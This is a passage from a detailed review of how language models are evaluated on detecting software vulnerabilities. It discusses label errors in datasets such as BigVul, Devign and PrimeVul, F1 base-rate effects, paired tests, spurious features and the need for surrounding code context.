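Claude with SWE-agent was the best of 12 combinations on OWASP but seventh by accuracy on real Java code. It then removed 21 of 22 false alarms from the C and C++ warnings and dismissed only one of 28 real flaws. Memorised answers cannot explain that result, but the C and C++ set includes warnings about suspicious comments and unused code, which may be easier to judge than whether an attacker can reach a flaw.

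A high removal rate also doesn't show how many real flaws a model dismissed. GPT-5, run in another agent program, OpenHands, removed 93% of the false alarms in real Java code, but the published percentages imply that it also dismissed 12 of 18 real flaws. On OWASP, Xiong and Zhang mainly report the share of safe programs still flagged, which a model could reduce to zero by dismissing every alarm.

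The evidence from larger code bases is mixed. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that the best techniques removed 94–98% of false alarms at the Chinese technology company Tencent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) used 200 warnings from Android device drivers, 40 of them confirmed bugs. Every language model missed some bugs when it made the final decision on each warning. In the paper's alternative method, the model found the relevant code and built a small test setup for a precise static analyser, which then made the decision. This method removed only 49–64% of the 160 false alarms but missed no confirmed bugs.

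### How well the case for artificial tests holds up

The presentation *Source Code Analysis Tool Evaluation* explains why researchers write tests instead of collecting them. In real code, it is hard to decide whether a warning is correct, to know what every tool missed, and to find examples of many different constructs. A suite like Juliet offers exact labels, programs known to be safe, and a separate count for each type of flaw.

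Real warnings were hard to label in Xiong and Zhang's study. Two experienced programmers initially disagreed on 7 of the 50 C and C++ warnings. One person labelled 48 of the 50 Java warnings, which took about 20 hours. If a similar share of the Java labels is debatable, correcting them could change the models' ranking.

Juliet has far fewer label errors than widely used datasets built from security fixes, but it still has some. Before version 1.3, 5,200 C test cases that were supposed to let an attacker run system commands did not do so on Unix. Black also lists 576 files in version 1.3, out of more than 100,000 in the C and C++ part, where the safe version still has a faulty check for numbers that are too large.

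Even with exact labels, researchers must also decide how to match a warning to a label. Xiong and Zhang count 904 false alarms from CodeQL on the OWASP Benchmark, but Iranmanesh and colleagues count 525. For weak random numbers, the first study found that CodeQL flagged every safe program, while the second found no false alarms. The results probably differ because Xiong and Zhang counted any warning in a program, even one about a different type of flaw.

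Juliet's safe programs are less reliable as ground truth than its flawed ones. "Safe" means only that a program lacks the intended flaw, and thousands of Juliet's test cases contain minor memory leaks. A model asked whether the code has any flaw could correctly report a leak and be marked wrong, so evaluators should ask about a specific type of flaw.

Many of Juliet's repairs are also unrealistic. In one case, the flawed function reads a number from the user and adds 1 without checking that the result will fit. One safe version adds the check, but another sets the number to 2. Black notes that such repairs are very different from those in real code. A model can recognise the second safe version from the lack of user input alone. This is little preparation for the repaired real programs that misled the models in SecLLMHolmes.

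The separate counts for each type of vulnerability are much more useful than the overall result. When Xiong and Zhang added SWE-agent, the share of OWASP false alarms that DeepSeek removed fell only from 89% to 87%. But it rose 42 points for command injection, where user input can become part of a system command, and fell 81 points for insecure cookies. Their 50 real Java warnings came from 16 CodeQL rules, and about three warnings per rule is far too few to reveal a pattern like this.

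The counts can also reveal a disagreement about the labels. With a single prompt, GPT-5 classified only 1.7% of the safe encryption programs as safe, while random guessing would get about half right. It probably applied a stricter standard for acceptable encryption than the benchmark does, and reading its explanations for those 116 programs could confirm this.

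## BigVul and PrimeVul, vulnerability labels taken from security fixes

Juliet contains deliberately planted flaws, but datasets of real vulnerabilities usually take their labels from fix commits. BigVul, a 2020 collection of 188,636 C and C++ functions, is one of the best-known of these. PrimeVul, from 2024, applies stricter rules to much of the same material. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 68% F1 on BigVul and 3% on PrimeVul, and better labels explain only part of the difference.

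### How one fix becomes several labels

BigVul follows links from public vulnerability reports to the commits that fixed the flaws. It labels every function changed in those commits as vulnerable and the other functions in the same files as safe, as is usual with this method.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, trace what this rule did to one fix in zstd, a compression library. The commit changed four functions, along the lines of this simplified extract:

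```diff
 size_t build_table(char *out, size_t room) {
+    if (room == 0) return ERROR_TOO_SMALL;
     out[0] = code;
     ...
 }

 size_t encode(char *out, size_t room) {
+    DEBUGLOG("encoding");
     ...
 }
```

The first function could write a byte past the end of its output buffer, and the new line prevents this. The commit only added debugging messages to the other three functions. BigVul labels all four as vulnerable, so a model that correctly classifies `encode` as safe is marked wrong.

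Sometimes the commit fixes no security flaw. In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) examined 70 functions that BigVul labels vulnerable and judged 32 of the labels wrong. About half of the 32 came from commits that BigVul had wrongly identified as the fix, often in Chromium, the browser project that supplies 36% of BigVul's vulnerable functions. The rest came from side changes in genuine fixes, such as replacing a number with a named constant of the same value.

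*DiverseVul* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) found that 4% of the labels checked in its own dataset, and 6% in a sample from three older ones, came from whitespace-only edits. It also rejected 10% to 12% of the labels because the flaw was spread over several functions. In a race condition, for example, two pieces of code interfere with each other, though neither may be wrong by itself.

Some functions in BigVul are also incomplete. Zhang and Chen describe an entry with only 23 lines of a 129-line function, and the flaw is in the missing lines.

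Undiscovered vulnerabilities make some of the safe labels wrong too. Croft, Babar and Chen (2022), in *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects*, tracked vulnerabilities through 22 Firefox releases. An average release had 20 reported vulnerabilities and at least 61 others discovered only in later releases. With about 9,600 files per release, the undiscovered vulnerabilities would make fewer than 1% of the safe labels wrong. But a detector that found all 81 vulnerabilities and raised no other alarms would have a measured precision of only about 25%, because 61 of its correct answers would count as false alarms.

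### How many labels survive a check

Chen and colleagues checked a random 50 of the 18,945 functions labelled vulnerable in DiverseVul, and another 50 from BigVul, CVEFixes and CrossVul combined. Ding and colleagues reused those results and checked 50 functions from each of several other sources. Three members of their team, including a senior security expert, read the code, the fix and the vulnerability report, and generally settled disagreements by majority vote.

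| Dataset | How the builders chose labels | Functions checked | Labels confirmed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | By hand | 50 | 94% | 84–98% |
| PrimeVul, report rule | Automatically | 50 | 92% | 81–97% |
| PrimeVul, one-function rule | Automatically | 50 | 86% | 74–93% |
| DiverseVul | Automatically | 50 | 60% | 46–72% |
| CVEFixes | Automatically | about 29 | 51.7% | 34–69% |
| BigVul | Automatically | about 32 | 25% | 13–42% |
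| Devign | Commits by hand, functions automatically | 50 | 24% | 14–37% |

The last column is calculated from the sample sizes and shows which true accuracies would fit each result. The figures for BigVul and CVEFixes are the least certain, because both datasets shared one sample of 50. BigVul's published percentages fit 8 correct labels out of 32, and those for CVEFixes fit 15 out of 29. (Some functions were in more than one dataset.)

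These samples are large enough to show that PrimeVul's labels are much better than BigVul's, but too small to show whether SVEN's are better than PrimeVul's. SVEN has 1,606 functions, half of them vulnerable, and covers nine types of flaw, while PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions and covers 140 types.

Some researchers built both DiverseVul and PrimeVul and helped write the papers that rated them, so an outside check is useful. Zhang and Chen cite one by Risse and colleagues, who examined 100 functions from each of three datasets and found real vulnerabilities in 39 from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul.

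### Why Devign scored 80% in one study and 24% in another

Devign's labels took far more manual work than BigVul's. Three security researchers spent about 600 hours reading commits from open-source projects and voting on which ones fixed vulnerabilities. But they judged whole commits, then gave every function changed in a commit the same label as the commit.

Croft and colleagues confirmed 80% of the 70 Devign labels they checked, while Ding and colleagues confirmed 24% of the 50 they checked. The gap is too large to be explained by chance differences between the samples.

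This is partly because the two teams defined a vulnerable function differently. Croft and colleagues accepted a label if the changed lines were relevant to the reported flaw. They also accepted labels on functions that call a vulnerable function, and labels in unclear cases. Ding and colleagues required the function to be a security risk by itself.

Ding and colleagues attribute the gap largely to their stricter criteria, but by their own breakdown, these criteria seem to account for less than half of it. They rejected 18% of the Devign labels because the flaw was spread over several functions, and none because the function had changed only to stay consistent with a fix. Accepting that 18% would raise their figure from 24% to 42%, still far below 80%.

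Most of the remaining gap comes from how each study decided which commits were related to security. Ding and colleagues rejected 58% of the labels as irrelevant to security, mostly because the whole commit was unrelated to it. One such commit had the message "remove ad-hoc leak checking code", where a keyword search would pick up the word "leak". Croft and colleagues rejected only about 16% of their sample for irrelevant changes or wrongly identified fixes. The 47% that Risse and colleagues found is closer to the stricter result, so 80% is probably too high. Still, a dataset's "label accuracy" depends heavily on who checks the labels and what they count as a vulnerability.

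### Checking every label by running the code

Zhang and Chen audited all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, rather than a sample. They used Claude Opus 5 as an agent that could edit files and run commands. For each function, the agent rebuilt the project, or at least the relevant part, from before the fix and tried to trigger the flaw. It then tried the same input on the fixed version.

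For the zstd fix, the agent compressed data into a 192-byte buffer that was slightly too small. The old version wrote one byte past the end, while the repaired version returned an error. The three functions with new debugging messages ran without a fault in both versions, so the agent rejected their labels.

When the agent failed to trigger a flaw, it could reject the label only if it also showed that the disputed lines had run, that its tools could have detected the flaw, and why the code was not at fault. Otherwise it left the case undecided.

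| Outcome | BigVul | DiverseVul | PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels audited | 10,900 | 18,945 | 6,004 |
| Flaw confirmed | 40.5% | 55.7% | 92.2% |
| Label rejected | 43.4% | 10.6% | 1.4% |
| Undecided or not tested | 16.1% | 33.7% | 6.3% |

A different team using a different method got a result for PrimeVul very close to the one its builders reported, which is good evidence that most of PrimeVul's vulnerable labels are correct. The share of correct labels in BigVul is higher than the 25% found in the earlier check, but well under 60% even if every undecided label is right.

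The agent's decisions seem about as reliable as those of human experts. Two of the researchers reviewed 581 of them without seeing the agent's verdicts, and supported at least 90% in every group. On BigVul, the agent agreed with Risse and colleagues on 77% of the functions that both had reached a decision on, the same rate at which two human teams had agreed with each other.

"Confirmed" is a fairly loose standard, though. It means that the function has a real defect, even if it isn't the reported one or an attacker can't reach it. In 17 of its 21 disagreements with Risse and colleagues, the agent confirmed a function that they considered secure.

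The audit took about 20 minutes of agent time per function and cost $60,000 in total. It covered only functions labelled vulnerable, so it gives little evidence about undiscovered flaws in those labelled safe. However, in a comparison of the three datasets, 10.5% of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable also appeared somewhere with a safe label.

### Marking the same answers again with corrected labels

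Croft and colleagues measured how wrong labels affect a detector's scores. They trained LineVul, which is built on a small language model, on each of three datasets and tested it on the 70 functions they had checked by hand. When they scored its answers against the corrected labels instead of the original ones, precision fell by 29% on Devign, 50% on BigVul and 80% on D2A, whose labels come from a static analyser's warnings. Recall did not change significantly.

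These drops are less informative than they look. All 70 functions in each test were originally labelled vulnerable, so every function LineVul flagged counted as correct, and its precision had to be 100%. After the labels were corrected, its precision was the share of flagged functions still labelled vulnerable. A program that flagged functions at random would have lost about 20, 46 and 71 points in the three tests, because those were the percentages of wrong labels.

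If recall stays the same when the wrong labels are removed, the model must have flagged the mislabelled functions about as often as the truly vulnerable ones. Croft and colleagues conclude that the model learned false patterns from the wrong labels. That is plausible, but they did not test whether a model trained on corrected labels does better.

Zhang and Chen did this, and their test sets also included safe functions. These are the F1 scores for two detectors on BigVul:

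| Detector | Original labels throughout | Same model, corrected test labels | Retrained on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 88.4% | 61.0% | 70.5% |
| LineVul | 85.5% | 59.4% | 66.5% |

LineVul's precision fell from 91% to 47% when the test labels changed, while its recall stayed at about 81%. So roughly half of the functions it flagged were false alarms that had counted as correct under BigVul's labels. The F1 scores of all five detectors in the study fell on both BigVul and DiverseVul.

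Retraining recovered some of the loss for four of the five detectors on each dataset. But LineVul's recall dropped to 66%, so retraining seems to have made it less likely to flag functions rather than better at finding flaws. When the researchers removed the relabelled functions from the BigVul test, the original LineVul scored 78.5% and the retrained one 71.5%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may not mean much.

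### PrimeVul's two labelling rules

PrimeVul combines the fix commits from BigVul, CVEFixes, CrossVul and DiverseVul. Ding and colleagues left out Devign because many of its commits were unrelated to security. They removed spaces, tabs and line breaks before comparing functions, which eliminated whitespace-only changes and copies that differed only in layout.

They then labelled a function vulnerable only if it met one of two rules. The one-function rule required it to be the only function the fix changed. The report rule required the public vulnerability report to name the function, or to name its file if the fix changed no other function in that file. Either rule would probably have prevented the three wrong labels in the zstd example, since that commit changed four functions.

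These rules reduce coverage. PrimeVul draws on four datasets but has fewer than half as many vulnerable functions as DiverseVul alone. It also leaves out many flaws that needed changes across a program rather than in one place. Those flaws may be harder to detect, so a score on PrimeVul does not show how well a model detects vulnerabilities in general.

PrimeVul still labels untouched functions safe without checking them, as the older datasets do.

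### Why F1 depends on the share of vulnerable functions

About 46% of the code in Devign is vulnerable, compared with about 6% in BigVul and about 3% in PrimeVul. This difference alone can change a detector's F1 a great deal.

Suppose a detector finds 70% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. This is how it would score on 10,000 functions:

| Vulnerable share | Flaws found | Flaws missed | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
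|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,500 | 1,500 | 250 | 93% | 0.80 |
| 5.8%, as in BigVul | 406 | 174 | 471 | 46% | 0.56 |
| 3%, close to PrimeVul | 210 | 90 | 485 | 30% | 0.42 |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. Its F1 falls because there are fewer flaws to find and more safe functions to raise false alarms about. For the last row, the calculation is:

F1 = 2 × 210 / (2 × 210 + 90 + 485) = 0.42

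A program that flagged every function as vulnerable would get an F1 of about 63% on Devign and 6% on PrimeVul. An F1 of 60% would therefore be impressive on PrimeVul but is no sign of skill on Devign.

### From 68% on BigVul to 3% on PrimeVul

The 7-billion-parameter model was StarCoder2, which Ding and colleagues fine-tuned separately on each dataset:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
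| BigVul | BigVul | 96.2% | 68.26% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 97.1% | 3.09% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 97.0% | 18.05% |

The well-known drop to 3.09% comes from a model trained on one dataset and tested on the other. The 18.05% figure is fairer for comparing the two benchmarks, because in that case each model was tested on the kind of data it was trained on.

We can estimate the model's results from its published scores. On BigVul, it found about 71% of the functions labelled vulnerable and wrongly flagged about 2% of the safe ones. This assumes the test set had the same proportion of vulnerable functions as BigVul overall. On PrimeVul, the same model found only about 12 of 695 vulnerable functions and raised about 70 false alarms. Its accuracy went up because it called almost everything safe.

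PrimeVul's lower share of vulnerable functions explains a small part of the fall in F1. If the model had kept its BigVul detection and false-alarm rates on a dataset with PrimeVul's 2.7% share, its F1 would have been about 56%.

The labels probably explain more of the drop. Correcting them lowered LineVul's score on BigVul by 26 points. But LineVul still scored 59% with corrected labels, so wrong labels alone are unlikely to explain a model's drop from 68% to 18%, let alone to 3%.

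Duplicates explain less than they first appear to. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set were copies of functions in its training set, compared with none in PrimeVul. But when Croft and colleagues removed copies and near-copies from a BigVul test, LineVul performed just as well. Duplicates mattered far more on D2A, where about 98% of the entries had a near-copy with the same label. Removing those from the test cut an overall performance measure by 82%.

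How the data is split may matter more. The usual BigVul split is random, so functions from the same fix can end up in both the training and test sets. If a developer repaired the same mistake in five functions, a model could train on four and recognise the fifth. PrimeVul keeps each commit together and tests on the newest 10%.

The age of the code alone seems to have a modest effect at most. Croft and colleagues found no significant decline when they tested models on progressively newer code. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) report that their detector was 6 points less accurate on PrimeVul's newest functions than on its older ones.

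Training on code from the same project can have a much larger effect. Chen and colleagues found that CodeT5 Small, another small language model, had an F1 of 45% on a random test set but 9% on projects left out of its training set. PrimeVul's split allows the same project in both training and test sets, so this result does not directly explain StarCoder2's drop, but it shows how much a detector can rely on patterns that don't carry over to other code.

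Ding and colleagues made all of these changes at once, so we don't know exactly how much each one lowered the score. Testing the same model on BigVul with corrected labels, then with duplicates removed, and then with the data split by date would show each effect much more clearly.

### A test with pairs and a limit on false alarms

Because F1 depends so much on the mix of cases, Ding and colleagues proposed two other measures.

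The paired test gives a model the vulnerable and repaired versions of a function separately. The two versions share at least 80% of their text. The model gets credit only if it labels both correctly, so one that always gives the same answer scores zero. Pairing makes it hard to score well using spurious features such as a function's length or project, which hardly differ between the two versions.

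The other measure, the Vulnerability Detection Score, is the share of vulnerable functions a detector misses when it may wrongly flag at most 0.5% of safe ones, so lower is better. Even after training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 missed 89.6% of the vulnerable functions at this limit. It found about 72 of 695, with up to 126 false alarms among the safe functions.

This measure is more informative for a developer than F1. CodeBERT, an older model, had a respectable F1 of 63% on BigVul but missed 82% of the flaws when its false alarms were kept this low. However, evaluators need to adjust how readily a detector raises an alarm, so the measure works only for detectors that give each function a risk score, not for a chatbot that only answers yes or no.

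In 2024, GPT-4 achieved the best result in the paired test when it reasoned step by step. It got both versions right in 12.9% of the 564 pairs, compared with 22.7% for random guessing. Ding and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 did no better than chance.

That comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4, because random guesses often differ between the two versions of a function, while a model tends to give nearly identical functions the same answer. When GPT-4's answers did differ, they were right in 73 pairs and exactly reversed in 47, a split that would be unlikely by chance.

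Subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones gives a better comparison. The result is equivalent to the OWASP Benchmark's score, on which random guessing gets about zero. GPT-4 gets 4.6 points, so it could tell the versions apart a little, but not well enough to be useful.

### Models from 2026 on PrimeVul

PrimeVul has changed slightly since then. *VulTriage* (2026), which presents a detector of the same name, describes a release with 435 test pairs. Lbath and Amini used those pairs to compare several detectors built on recent open-weight models:

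| Model and method | Accuracy | Both versions right | Reversed | Right minus reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, REVA | 60.0% | 22.3% | 2.3% | 20.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, VulTriage | 59.2% | 26.0% | 7.6% | 18.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, VulAgent | 52.8% | 14.3% | 8.7% | 5.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, REVA | 59.5% | 22.1% | 3.0% | 19.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, VulTriage | 53.9% | 16.1% | 8.3% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4, in 2024 | 52.3% | 12.9% | 8.3% | 4.6 |

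(Guessing would give 50% accuracy. GPT-4's row is for the earlier 564 pairs, and its accuracy is calculated from the published results.)

VulTriage and VulAgent call the model several times and add information about the code or about types of flaw. REVA feeds the model's internal activity to a small classifier, which Lbath and Amini trained on PrimeVul, instead of asking the model for an answer. When they asked the same models for a verdict using the same prompt, accuracy was close to chance, 7 to 9 points below REVA's. The models' internal activity apparently contains information about flaws that their answers don't reflect, although the classifier may also have learned some patterns specific to PrimeVul.

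Stronger models do better, especially with good instructions. In *MetaVul* (Ceka, Garg and colleagues, 2026), an agent repeatedly rewrote the harness, the code that prepares the prompt and interprets the answer. The agent learned from 202 pairs taken from other datasets, and the researchers then tested the resulting harnesses on 430 PrimeVul pairs. The best harness for DeepSeek V4 Flash raised the share of pairs in which the model got both versions right by 25.8 points, from about 14% to about 39%. A harness developed with an older model raised Claude Opus 5's score by 14.7 points, which implies a rise from about 21% to 36%.

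These results are well above those from 2024, but the models still failed on most pairs. Label errors are no longer a good explanation, because even if about 8% of PrimeVul's vulnerable labels are wrong, a perfect detector could still get around 92% of the pairs right. Contamination is not a good explanation either, since having seen the public fixes in training would tend to raise the scores.

A model that does poorly on these tests may still be good at finding vulnerabilities. Ceka and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 has discovered previously unknown flaws in real software, yet an independent security company found in April 2026 that the model struggled to tell PrimeVul's vulnerable functions from the repaired ones. In the *MetaVul* test, the detector was given a single function and no tools, and one function may not contain enough information to decide whether it is vulnerable.

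Claude Opus 5 got roughly a third of the PrimeVul pairs right from the code alone, but it confirmed 92% of PrimeVul's vulnerable labels in Zhang and Chen's audit. For the audit, it could run the program and read the surrounding code. It also had the fix, which made the task much easier, so the difference between the two results isn't a fair measure of how much tools help. Still, the results suggest that a low PrimeVul score is a poor guide to what a model can do with a whole project.

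### Newer datasets and more detailed labels

Some newer datasets use language models to clean up the labels. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* reports that in CleanVul, a model rates each change from 0 to 4 for how likely it is to fix a vulnerability, which helps filter out test updates and other unrelated edits. TitanVul combines seven public datasets and uses several language-model agents to check the fixes, keeping those that repair a real flaw understandable from the function alone. It supplied most of the pairs used to improve the harnesses in *MetaVul*.

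This takes much less work than running every program, but it could make a test too easy. If the agents discard flaws they don't understand, the remaining flaws will tend to be ones that language models can recognise.

*ChainVul* (2026) goes beyond yes-or-no labels and instead describes the root cause of each flaw, including the statements needed to trigger it and the conditions under which this happens. A model's report has to match that description, so a model gets no credit for calling a function vulnerable for the wrong reason. To check the labels, experts worked out the key statements for 100 randomly chosen flaws, and three independent versions had to agree. GPT-5.5 does the matching, so a model can also lose a point when GPT-5.5 misjudges its answer.

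## When the code shown cannot settle the label

A label can be correct and still be impossible to work out from the code a model sees. Most vulnerability tests show the model only one function, but whether a function is vulnerable often depends on the rest of the program. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) found this problem in nearly every function they examined from three popular datasets.

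### A division that is only sometimes dangerous

Their main example is CVE-2021-29599, a flaw in TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running machine-learning models on phones. This is a simplified version:

```c
1  int resize_outputs(int input_size, int num_splits) {
2      if (input_size % num_splits != 0)
3          return ERROR;
4      int slice_size = input_size / num_splits;
5      ...
6  }
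```

The `%` operator gives the remainder of a division, so the program crashes on line 2 if `num_splits` is zero. The function never checks for this, but it is safe if all its callers do.

Suppose 100 programs contain this exact function and 30 of them let a zero through. The correct label is "vulnerable" for those 30 and "safe" for the other 70. A model that always gives the same answer to the same code can get at most 70 right. Better labels would not help, because all 100 are already correct. Correcting the labels does fix BigVul's mistake with the zstd fix, where it labelled functions vulnerable because of new debugging messages.

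Datasets with cleaner labels still contain such cases. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two from PrimeVul. One is a one-line MariaDB function that reports whether an expression is constant. The fix changes the function's return value, and neither version looks dangerous unless the reader knows how the query optimiser uses that value. The other is a Linux function that releases a lock and crashes only if a caller passes it a null pointer.

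### How often one function is not enough

Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection, published from 2020 to 2024 in leading security and software engineering venues. Of these, 88% defined the task as deciding whether a single function is vulnerable. Only 10 papers used whole files, commits, programs or repositories.

Two security researchers spent over 150 hours reading 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 each from BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul, along with the fixes and any vulnerability reports. They confirmed 151 of the labels, but none of these 151 flaws could be identified from the function alone. If 2% of such functions had flaws that could be identified this way, a random sample of 151 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

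These are the main reasons, added up across the three datasets:

| What the answer depends on | Functions |
|---|---|
| Another function that this one calls | 73 |
| Arguments that callers pass in | 64 |
| Global variables and macros | 9 |
| Type declarations elsewhere in the code | 3 |
| The system the program runs on | 2 |

The researchers also took 30 functions labelled safe from each dataset, tried to write a program in which each would be vulnerable, and succeeded for 82 of the 90. In one short program, a function from the web cache Varnish crashes on a null pointer. Together, these results are the basis for their claim that over 90% of functions need outside context.

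The two researchers agreed on 98% of the functions when judging whether a flaw needed context. They also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.96, which is meant to discount chance agreement. That value seems to be based on chance agreement of 50%. When nearly every answer is the same, chance agreement is close to 98%, and kappa should be near zero. The finding may still be right, but the agreement supports it less than the paper suggests.

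The standard for needing context is also strict. Many C functions that take a pointer will crash if a caller passes a null one, so it is often easy to invent a dangerous caller. The function alone cannot make a reader certain, but it can still contain useful evidence. If it copies data from a network packet without checking the length, a reader has good reason to suspect a flaw. A model could therefore do better than chance by guessing sensibly.

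A reader's prior knowledge also matters. *VULPO* (2025) describes CVE-2025-21982, where a Linux driver uses the result of `devm_kasprintf` without checking for null. A small model, Qwen3-4B, consistently labeled the driver function safe until the prompt included the code of the functions it relied on. An experienced Linux programmer would probably know that this call can fail. A larger model might have learned this in training, or might even have memorized the callers from a public project.

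Because some labels depend on context, a model that sees only one function can do only so well, but nobody knows what the limit is. Researchers could estimate it by asking experts for their best guess from the function alone and scoring those guesses the same way as the models' answers.

### What word counts can achieve

If the functions do not contain enough information, it is surprising that trained models score so well. Risse and colleagues suspected spurious features, which are surface traits that happen to go with the labels. To test this, they trained a simple classifier on nothing but the number of times each word appears in a function. These two fragments look the same to it:

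```c
if (n == 0) return;          share = total / n;
share = total / n;           if (n == 0) return;
```

The left one is safe and the right one can crash, but the word counts are identical.

Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. This table compares the classifier with the best published models the researchers found. The last column follows from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset:

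| Dataset and measure | Word counts | Best trained model | Flagging every function |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul, F1 | 86% | 96% | 9% |
| Devign, F1 | 62% | 68% | 65% |
| Devign, accuracy | 63% | 68% | 48% |
| DiverseVul, F1 | 11% | 48% | 10% |

Suppose a test has 1,000 functions, 100 of them from one project. Of those 100, 80 are vulnerable, compared with only 20 of the other 900. Suppose also that all of that project's functions contain a certain logging command and none of the others do. A model that flags every function with that command, without checking for flaws, will find 80 of the 100 vulnerable functions and raise 20 false alarms, so its precision, recall and F1 will all be 80%.

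The BigVul result is the most convincing. A perfect analyst would score badly there because many of the labels are wrong. If 39% of the vulnerable labels are right, as in the researchers' sample, an analyst who flags exactly those functions gets a recall of 39% and an F1 of 56%. Even if every label that Zhang and Chen left undecided is right, the analyst's F1 would be only about 72%. To score 86% or 96%, a model has to reproduce many of the wrong labels, and relying on surface traits is a likely way to do that.

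The other two datasets support the argument less well. On Devign, the word-count classifier's F1 was slightly below that of a program that flags everything, so F1 is uninformative. Accuracy is more useful, because the classifier beat the 52% from always answering "safe" and came within five points of the best model. On DiverseVul, word counts were almost useless, so something else must explain the trained model's 48%. The model may have learned more complicated patterns specific to particular projects, since Chen and colleagues found that the same kind of model did far worse on projects it had not trained on.

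Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove the published models rely on spurious features. But elsewhere they call spurious correlations "the only plausible explanation" for the high scores, which is a stronger claim than their results support.

Paired tests like PrimeVul's make spurious features much less useful, but they do not supply the missing context. A model that flags code whenever a caller could misuse it may flag both the vulnerable and the repaired version of a function, because the repaired version usually still relies on assumptions about its callers.

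This may be one reason stronger models have often gained so little on paired tests. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) notes that on two such benchmarks, the leading models' scores differed by only four to six points from those of open models with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

### Whether handwritten tests avoid the problem

Handwritten tests mostly avoid this problem because they are complete programs. In the Juliet-style example that copies 100 numbers into a space for 50, both sizes are in the function, so no caller can make it safe. In TypeEvalPy, a parameter's type depends on the calls to its function, but those calls are in the same short program.

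This works only if the evaluator shows the model the whole program. Some Juliet cases pass data through several functions or files, so splitting them into single functions would bring the problem back. A few facts, such as who can reach the prompt in the earlier `eval(input())` example, are not in any program.

Completeness does not guarantee a fair test either, since names and comments can still give the answer away.

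### Letting a model abstain or state its conditions

Risse and colleagues suggest letting a model answer that it cannot tell, but they note that in their sample, a model that answered only when the function settled the question would have abstained on all 151 vulnerable functions. Models may also be bad at abstaining, since *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions.

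A more useful answer would state when the function is unsafe. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) presents Creed, a tool that lists potential vulnerabilities and the assumptions behind them. For the TensorFlow Lite function, the answer could be "vulnerable if a caller can pass zero", which is true whatever the callers do.

The paper proposes scoring such reports by recall, the share of known vulnerabilities that match at least one finding. Recall alone would reward a tool for listing every conceivable danger. Since people could invent a dangerous context for 82 of 90 safe functions, such a list could be very long. An evaluator would also need to check how many of the conditions can occur in the real program.

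### Adding the surrounding code to the prompt

Several newer benchmarks supply the missing code. Yildiz, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, built one called JitVul from 879 PrimeVul vulnerabilities. They tested two models in three ways: with the function alone, with up to five related callers and callees (functions that it calls) in the prompt, and as agents that could look up callers and callees themselves. This table shows how often the models labelled both the vulnerable and the repaired version correctly:

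| Model and prompt | Function alone | Related functions added | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic | 1.0% | 1.0% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 15.0% | 18.7% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, basic | 3.4% | 2.1% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step | 3.4% | 4.9% | 16.8% |

Adding related functions to the prompt made little difference. The agents did better, but they also reason in steps, which may explain much of their gain. Asking GPT-4o to work step by step raised its score from 1% to 15% without any extra code. As scores rose, models also tended to label both versions wrongly more often, so the real improvement is probably smaller than the scores suggest.

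F1 gives the opposite ranking. GPT-4o, given the basic prompt and only the function, had an F1 of 66%, higher than any of the agents, but flagging every function would score 67% on this balanced test.

In *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) report a much clearer benefit from context. They tested 13 models on 400 pairs. Most models were 50% to 55% accurate when shown only the function, while DeepSeek-R1 reached 67% when given context.

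In one example of why context can matter, the repaired version of a function calls `erealloc` to request more memory. GPT-4o warned that this call might fail and return a null pointer, but in this project `erealloc` ends the program when it fails. If the model weren't shown the definition of `erealloc`, the test would penalise it for a reasonable answer.

But the 67% reflects more than added context. The researchers also changed the scoring, so that a false alarm about repaired code counts only if the model blames the original flaw. They used their knowledge of each flaw to choose the relevant code and tell the model which parameters to ignore, hints that a programmer looking for an unknown flaw would not have. They also left out callers, so their method would not settle the label in the TensorFlow Lite example.

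Li, Zhang and colleagues found that raw context lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 3.2 points in all six comparisons, which covered two small models on three datasets. But the total input was limited to 1,024 tokens, so a long function left little room for context. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found that a substantial share of vulnerable functions on their own exceed the input limits common in this research.

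The researchers did better with a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which they trained on written explanations of flaws and gave summaries of the most relevant context. It scored 67.8% on PrimeVul. The score fell to 65.4% without the step that selects and summarises context, and to 52.5% without the training on explanations, so most of the gain seems to come from learning to reason about flaws.

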